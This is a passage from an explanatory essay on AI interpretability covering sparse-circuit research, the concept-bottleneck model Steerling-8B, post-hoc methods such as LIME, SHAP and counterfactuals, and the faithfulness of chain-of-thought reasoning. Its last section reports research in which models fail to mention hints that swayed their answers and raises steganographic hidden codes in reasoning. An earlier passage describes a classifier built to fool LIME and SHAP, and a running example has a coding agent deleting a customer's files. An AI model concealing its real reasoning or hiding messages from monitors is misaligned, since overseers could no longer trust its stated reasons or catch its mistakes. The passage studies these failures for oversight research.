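The whole mechanism has 12 parts and nine connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers think they might have found the circuit even if they hadn't known the task.

A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Anyone who knows this can predict two mistakes. In a very long nested list, the average will be too low, so the model will close only one bracket. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment will raise the average, so the model may close two when it should close one. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Dense models of similar ability also made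 mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

The software firm would want this kind of understanding of its coding agent, because its engineers could then work out in advance which instructions would lead the agent to delete the wrong folder.

But the researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even the bracket circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. On harder tasks, several neurons often still shared a concept.

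### Can people explain a single weight?

A circuit explains how a network does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for short rules that describe everywhere a weight matters. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read the text at those places and proposed 100 candidate rules, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

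To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here *L*<sub>full</sub> is the intact model's loss, *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss without the weight, and *L*<sub>rule</sub> is the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it under the rule leaves the loss 0.0002 above *L*<sub>full</sub>, the recovery is 80%.

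To pass, a rule must have a recovery of at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere *except* where the rule applies must recover no more than 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, since otherwise "always" would be a perfect rule for every weight.

The researchers sampled nonzero weights from four models. These are the shares for which they found a rule that passed:

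| Model | Type | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on ten new samples of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model | Sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Story model, same architecture | Dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparsity raised the share of explainable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's remaining weights still had no reliable rule. Reliable rules were more common among the weights that matter most, covering about a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models. Even a good rule only describes *when* a weight matters, and someone would still have to work out what it contributes in those cases.

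### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better training methods could reduce this, but the hardware is a harder problem. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the few scattered weights in a sparse model don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other circuits can do about 60 trillion.

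The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although a wider network with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and more readable. They hope eventually to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

A sparse model might still help people understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training aimed to make hybrid runs, in which one model did the early layers and the other did the rest, match the dense model's output.

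They then took a channel in a sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, switched it from double to single, and used the bridge to make the same change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are promising, but they come from two hand-picked channels in four-layer networks and don't show that the two models work alike in general. The team suggests building bridged models for narrow subjects such as deception, which would take fewer resources than translating everything a frontier model does.

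### Adding named concepts to a dense model

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion parameters, a size at which sparse training would be far too expensive. The company took the concept bottleneck, which earlier researchers had used for images, and adapted it to text. It published the details six months later in Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). All the results below come from Guide Labs itself, but outsiders can check them because the company has released the base model's weights.

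Nobody had labelled enough text with concepts to train a model of this size. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, covering subjects and styles of writing. A smaller model used these concepts to label the whole training set, about 11 billion passages. In a small study, people rated possible names for groups of words typical of a concept. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

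An ordinary transformer ends with a list of numbers, *h*, which it converts into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits this list into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, *k̂*, comes from the named concepts. Each has its own vector, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, *û*, works the same way for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model finds for itself during training. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the concepts leave over. The score for a token *y* is then also a sum:

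$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where *W<sub>y</sub>* is the token's own vector. This resembles the additive model for the refused loan, with concepts in place of income and debt. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each score.

The training loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{indep}}$$

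*L*<sub>text</sub> penalises wrong token predictions. *L*<sub>concept</sub> penalises named concepts whose activations don't match the labels. Since each label covers a whole passage, the training program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. *L*<sub>rec</sub> trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and *L*<sub>indep</sub> discourages them from repeating the named ones. Training also removes some of the remainder at random, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

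### Three ways to trace an output

Steerling-8B's developers offer three attributions for each passage the model writes. One of these, concept attribution, computes the exact sum of each concept's contributions to the scores of the tokens in the passage.

Input attribution estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank. This is easier than usual with Steerling-8B because it is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, so its training included many blanks. But the method also runs the model on a series of blends between the blank and the real word, and these blends never occur in training.

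Steerling-8B's training-data attribution searches the training set for passages similar to the output. Guide Labs' announcement described these passages as the data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity. The similarity is also measured indirectly. A different model produced the index of passages, so a small network translates Steerling-8B's activations to match the index.

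If Steerling-8B had been running the coding agent, the engineer might have seen that a concept such as "file deletion" raised the score of the fatal command. She wouldn't have learned why the concept was active, because that depends on the underlying transformer, which holds about 96% of the parameters and is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

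### Do the concept labels drive the output?

Training pushes each named concept to match its label, but a concept could match perfectly and still have little effect on what the model writes. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects its named concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect), which shows only that the labels fit the text.

The equation for *h* makes the worry more serious because it defines the remainder as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to *h*. If a concept's activation were wrong, the remainder would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. The important test is therefore how well the model works without the remainder. Guide Labs reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

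Madsen and colleagues also measure how much of each score comes from concepts:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

The average was 87.6% after the main stages of training. This figure can overstate the concepts' role because the formula ignores signs, so contributions that cancel out still count. If the named concepts added 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtracted 5 and the remainder added 1, the formula would give 91%, even though the entire net score came from the remainder.

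The 87.6% also combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much passes through concepts people can read. That share could be small, since training pushes the unnamed concepts to carry everything the named ones miss. Removing the unnamed concepts as well as the remainder would be a much better test of the labels.

The developers' best evidence comes from steering, where they add a concept's vector to the network's activations while it writes. They did this for 72 random concepts, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the writing. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores:

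| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering works, so the vectors can affect what the model writes. But it made the writing worse, and before the further training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers steered. They link this failure to rarer concepts. The further training included exercises that rewarded the model for responding to steering, so the last row partly measures how well it learned those exercises. Even after this training, steering did no better overall than describing the concept in the prompt had done before it.

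Another test supports the labels more directly. For a sample of named concepts, the developers listed the tokens whose scores each vector raises most, and a language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 before the steering exercises, when training had not directly rewarded such a match. So the vectors mostly raise the scores of words that fit their labels. It remains unclear how much the vectors contribute when nobody is steering.

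### What did the concepts cost in capability?

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. These are some of their results, as percentages:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
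| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The developers say Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the other models on average. That is roughly right, but it scores almost 16 points below the best of them, and all six date from 2025 or earlier.

This comparison can't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models differ in too many other ways. Some of Steerling-8B's shortfall comes from training choices unrelated to the concepts. Its developers found that they had hidden too many tokens late in training, which hurt its general knowledge, and had included too little mathematics and code. They corrected both only in a later, shorter stage.

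Steerling-8B's developers also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computation. They concluded that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale. This is encouraging, but the smallest models are a poor guide because the module made up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model. The developers predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B and got 2.72, which is close. However, that forecast was for a model with the concept module, so its accuracy is evidence that the trend is predictable and does not show that the module does little harm to performance.

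In smaller trials, Madsen and colleagues trained a stricter version without the remainder, so everything had to pass through the concepts. This version lost enough capability that they kept the remainder.

Steerling-8B is also a long way from the frontier. Its training took about 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 130 times as many. After the later training stage, Steerling-8B solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, so it couldn't have done the coding agent's job.

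The most useful next experiment would be to train a second version of Steerling-8B with the same data and computation but no concept module, and compare the two on the same benchmarks. If the difference in scores were small, and stayed small in a larger pair of models, there would be good reason to think that frontier developers could adopt the design without losing much performance. The main stage of Steerling-8B's training took about three weeks on 320 graphics processors, which any of those developers could easily spare.

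## What does an explanation computed after the fact tell you?

A bank that keeps an opaque model can still experiment on it by changing the income on an application, running the model again and seeing how the output changes. Many post-hoc methods do this repeatedly and summarise the results in a few numbers or a sentence. The best-known ones produce what Schwalbe and Finzel call local explanations, which cover a single decision, not the whole model.

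Post-hoc explanations are often correct answers to a narrow technical question. They mislead when someone reads them as answers to a different question, such as what an applicant should change or whether the model discriminates.

### A simple model of one decision

One approach is to fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one, but only for cases very similar to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular version called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain how a classifier labelled a product review, LIME goes through these steps:

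1. It makes several thousand copies of the review, each with some words deleted at random.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of words, say ten.

The explanation consists of those ten words and their weights in the linear model. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

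$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *x* is the review, *z* is one of the copies, and *z′* lists the words left in that copy. Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. *D* measures how far a copy is from the original, and σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy at 2σ gets 0.02.

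Changing σ or drawing a new set of random copies can change the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this random sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME that users shouldn't overlook.

To check LIME's accuracy, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is a good result, but models that small can be understood without LIME, and with a real black box there is no known correct answer to check the explanation against.

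### Dividing up a refusal

Another approach is to divide the output among the input variables. Suppose the bank's opaque model gives the refused applicant a 0.20 probability of repaying. An analyst wants to know how much of this is due to her debt and how much to her late payments. He replaces one or both with baseline values, such as those of a typical borrower, and gets these outputs:

| Which of her own values the model receives | Estimated probability of repayment |
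| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.60 |
| Late payments only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The effect of her debt depends on which inputs the model already has. If the analyst enters her debt first, the estimate falls by 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.60. If he enters her late payments first, the debt then lowers it by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.20. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players, averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Her debt therefore gets −0.20. Late payments lower the estimate by 0.20 or 0.40, depending on the order, so they get −0.30. The two attributions add up to −0.50, the total fall from 0.70 to 0.20.

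With more variables, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all input variables, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the variables in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are missing. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in *S* come before variable *i*.

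Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on Shapley values. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. A missing variable must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whichever other variables are present, its attribution must not fall. They also showed that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if the analyst sets its weights with a particular formula.

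### Why an attribution isn't advice

The three properties ensure that SHAP shares out the output consistently. None of them concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something.

Suppose the bank again lends at 0.5 or above. If the applicant reduced her debt to the baseline, the model's estimate would rise to 0.50, just enough for the loan. If she took the −0.20 for debt as a forecast, she would expect only 0.40 and a refusal. Restoring late payments to the baseline instead would raise the estimate by 0.40, although their attribution is only −0.30.

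The forecasts fail because the two problems make each other worse. Separately, they lower the estimate by 0.10 and 0.20. Having both lowers it by a further 0.20, and SHAP assigns half of that to each. But if she fixes either problem, all of the extra 0.20 disappears.

Attributions can also exaggerate what a change would achieve. A model might give 0.20 to anyone who has either problem or both. For someone with both, each problem would get an attribution of −0.25, but fixing only one would leave the output at 0.20.

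The explanation also depends on the baseline. Most models can't run with a value missing, so SHAP has to replace each value it removes. In principle, it averages over people who share the applicant's other values, but analysts often assume that the variables are independent and use values from anyone in the dataset. This can create impossible applicants, such as a woman with no debt and large monthly repayments. The model's outputs for these applicants then affect the explanation.

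Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute as the number of input variables grows, since twenty variables already have about a million possible subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard, so software has to approximate the values for most large models.

### Following the slope

An analyst with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*, which is how fast the output changes as each input variable changes. For a photograph, software can colour each pixel by the size of its gradient. The resulting saliency map shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to.

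A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation gives *x* no credit, even though *x* produced the entire output.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input:

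$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope, 0.5, times the distance, 2, gives 1, the full output. Like Shapley values, these attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

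The two methods can still disagree. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values assign half to each input, because neither can raise the output while the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

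They turned to axioms because they couldn't find a reliable experimental test. When an explanation looked wrong, they couldn't tell whether the method, the model or the altered inputs were at fault. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique, and proves four corrected versions. Someone still has to decide which axioms suit the question.

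### Describing a different outcome

The applicant may not care how much each variable contributed if she can find out what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people this. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with an income of £45,000.

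To find such a statement, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for a changed input *x′* that gives the desired output *y′* and is as close as possible to the real input *x*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

In practice, the computer raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. MAD<sub>k</sub>, the median absolute deviation, measures how much variable *k* usually varies between people. Dividing by it measures each change relative to that variation. This distance also favours answers that are easier to explain because they change only a few variables.

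The choice of distance can change the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For one student, a plain squared distance raised the earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, while the scaled distance raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

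Two of the five students in this example were black, and the scaled search changed both their exam scores and their race, which it changed to white. It didn't change the race of the white students. The counterfactuals therefore showed that the network's output depended on race, although the researchers hadn't examined its 941 weights.

The table of outputs already contains two counterfactuals for the refused applicant. She would have got the loan with baseline debt, or with baseline late payments. The one about debt is probably more useful, since she can't erase late payments from her record. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which variables they can change.

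A counterfactual is easy to verify, because the bank can run the model on the altered application. But like the figures in the additive model's loan table, it assumes that everything else stays the same. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that an accurate model of how variables affect each other would be extremely hard to build and to explain to the public.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

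A saliency map looks convincing when it highlights the bird in a picture of a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made a new map after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially.

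Maps from plain gradients changed when parts of the network were made random. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while working back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but the bird remained visible in the map because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. Anyone who judged the map by eye could easily have missed that the network had lost everything it learned in training.

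In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The guided backpropagation maps for these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Later work made these results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the sanity checks on these tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the network's weights.

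Passing the tests also proves little. A program that used the weights to seed random noise would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist, therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still sometimes conclude too much from them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to its own image model, found that the maps changed, and inferred that the maps highlight what the model really sees.

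The 2026 checklist also describes insertion curves, which test whether the highlighted pixels matter. The tester starts with a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of their attributions, and checks whether the output rises quickly. This is closer to what people want to know, but half-restored images are unlike anything in the training data, which is the same problem that led Sundararajan and colleagues to axioms.

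### What should an analyst do when methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanation methods at work, and 21 said they often got conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network they trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

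Explanation methods can disagree even about a model that anyone can read. Suppose a logistic regression subtracts 0.05 from the log-odds for each thousand of debt and 0.8 for each late payment. An applicant owes 22 thousand and has made one late payment, while the average applicant owes 20 thousand and has made 0.2 late payments.

| Method | Debt | Late payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −0.05 | −0.80 |
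| Gradient times input | −1.10 | −0.80 |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | −0.10 | −0.64 |

Debt is the more important variable in one row and late payments in the other two. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds of thousands, the gradient for debt would be −5, and debt would come first in the gradient row too. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit, gradient times input gives each variable's whole term in the sum, and SHAP gives how much that term differs from an average person's.

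Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account quite well. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients. But the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. The fact that the methods answer different questions can't fully explain the disagreement, since they also found signs that it grows with model complexity.

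When practitioners were asked how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the explanation methods agree more. That might reduce disputes, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. It would be better to choose the question first and then use a method that can answer it.

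### Can an attribution predict what a change would do?

For many models, the warning against using attributions as advice is much stronger than the loan example suggests, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear, roughly, if a variable that acts alone gets the attribution it would get by itself.

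Suppose a model uses only debt, gives our applicant 0.20, and gives 0.45 on average across all applicants. Completeness requires debt's attribution to be −0.25, the difference between the two. Two models could fit this description yet respond differently if she pays off a little debt. In one, the estimate rises. In the other, it falls at first, and only much larger repayments would help. The attribution is the same in both, so nobody could use it to decide whether she should pay off a little.

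Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to several variables and any pair of local behaviours. Suppose a user tries to infer from the attribution whether raising a variable increases or decreases the output. Let the test's sensitivity and specificity be its worst-case rates of correctly identifying each behaviour. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this bound, so the user can't guarantee doing any better than guessing. A zero attribution is no more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, though such values don't establish that.

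The theorem requires a model flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than far from her, which neural networks usually are and linear models are not. It describes the worst case, so the explanation methods might do better on real networks. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved variables by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether increasing a variable would help about as well as guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

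Their remedy is to state the question and then run the model many times to answer it. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off some debt would help, the bank can run the model with twenty lower amounts of debt. This takes more computation than reading off one number, but for a single loan the extra computation would be trivial.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines correlated inputs, which are a problem for additive models too. If one model relies mainly on total debt and an equally accurate one relies mainly on monthly repayments, no single ranking of the two variables can be faithful to both models. The bank can let the ranking change when it switches models, keep one ranking that is wrong for one of the models, or leave the two variables tied.

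The core of the proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. The result is limited in scope, so a bank with one fixed model can still rank the variables faithfully for that model. But if the bank retrains the model every year, the main reason it gives for refusing the same applicant may change from debt to repayments, even if the decision and her circumstances stay the same.

### The case for using them anyway

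Ribeiro and colleagues value LIME because it works with any model, including future ones, so analysts can compare very different models in the same terms. LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, though it took about ten minutes to explain one by an image network.

The best evidence in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is about finding bugs. The paper describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which was right about 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the classifier was tested on a new set of web pages, it was right about only 57.3% of them.

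A second version, from which the researchers had removed many of these words, scored 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the original on the newsgroup test. Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. In another experiment, an image classifier detected wolves by their snowy backgrounds. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

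Most of the criticism doesn't undermine this use, because an engineer needs only a lead she can check. If LIME points to "Posting", she can delete the word and rerun the classifier, losing a few minutes if the lead is false.

An explanation that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. In 2020, Slack and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, built a biased classifier for which LIME and SHAP produced explanations that didn't reveal the bias. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs. A dishonest bank could train its model to recognise these inputs and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. A regulator who accepted the bank's SHAP report would have no protection against this.

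Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare local approximations to Newton's physics, which is wrong in general but accurate enough for most engineering. Engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues think explanations from methods like LIME can be equally useful to experts who know the methods' limits, but complain that researchers seldom test or describe those limits. An applicant who receives three attributions in a letter cannot tell how far to trust them.

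### Would a faithful explanation replace the model?

Rudin argued that an explanation of a black box is either perfect, in which case it could replace the model, or wrong about some applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues partly agree, saying that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Lundberg and Lee likewise say that a simple model is its own best explanation.

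But the dilemma assumes that the explanation has to cover every applicant. The statement "with baseline debt, this application would have scored 0.50" is perfectly faithful to the model, yet the bank couldn't use it to score anyone else. An explanation can be accurate without making the model redundant if its claim is narrow enough.

Rudin's objection is stronger against LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one and will be wrong in places. The software can measure how well the simpler model fits the sampled cases, and a bank could report that figure. But a good average fit doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right about the change the applicant has in mind.

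Her practical advice also holds. If a readable model is about as accurate, the bank can calculate the same counterfactuals from it and also show the applicant the rest of the reasoning. The argument for post-hoc methods is strongest when no readable model is accurate enough.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, says this is now normal wherever institutions rely on language models, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He still rejects post-hoc explanation, arguing that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model that made the decision. He proposes that experts specify the relevant variables and their probabilities in a network in advance. The network would do the reasoning, and the language model would translate between it and ordinary text. He admits the translation is an unsolved problem.

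Leonelli's objection is fair against LIME but less so against counterfactuals. If the bank claims that baseline debt would have been enough for approval, the applicant's lawyer can ask it to run the model on exactly that application. Because the claim is about the model itself, the result would show whether it is true.

The same approach could help investigate the deleted files. Engineers could restore a copy of the server, remove or reword one sentence of the instruction, and run the coding agent again. They would need the original instruction, files and model version, and they would have to repeat each run because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the agent deleted the folder in 18 of 20 runs with the phrase "old data" and in none with "old log files", they would have good evidence that the wording mattered. They still wouldn't know how the model got from that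 phrase to the command that deleted the files.

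## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Current language models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question or run a command. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the coding agent wrote a chain of thought before it deleted the customer's files, the engineers might find a passage like "The user wants old data removed. This folder hasn't changed since 2023, so it counts as old."

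The passage doesn't fully fit any of the five routes. It reads like a post-hoc explanation, but the model wrote it before the deletion and it may have helped cause the deletion. The firm can store it with its other logs, but unlike a log of commands, which records what happened, it only suggests why. Anyone can read the passage, but that doesn't make the network that produced it any less opaque.

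Written reasoning can affect a model's answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before each token, but writing down intermediate results lets it spread a long calculation over many tokens. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. A researcher can change the 340 to 350 and let the model continue. If the answer rises from 408 to 418, the model was using the written number.

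A reason the model gives afterwards is weaker evidence. If the customer asks the agent why it deleted the folder, the model writes new text based on the record of the conversation, and that text played no part in the deletion. The explanation may still be informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites work by Mayne and colleagues on 18 frontier models, which found that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour.

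### How written reasoning can mislead

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a readable chain of thought can be unfaithful. One is that the model may in effect have settled on an answer before it writes its reasons. Researchers test for this by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning.

The model may also need the extra tokens to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. When it generates later tokens, it can use the activations from earlier ones as well as the words themselves. To test for this, researchers edit or shorten the text, as in the multiplication example, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

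The wording of the reasoning could even carry a hidden code (steganography). If the model does worse after someone paraphrases the text, the exact words probably helped it in a way an ordinary reader couldn't see.

### What happens when researchers plant a hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that later researchers have mostly copied. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as normal and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

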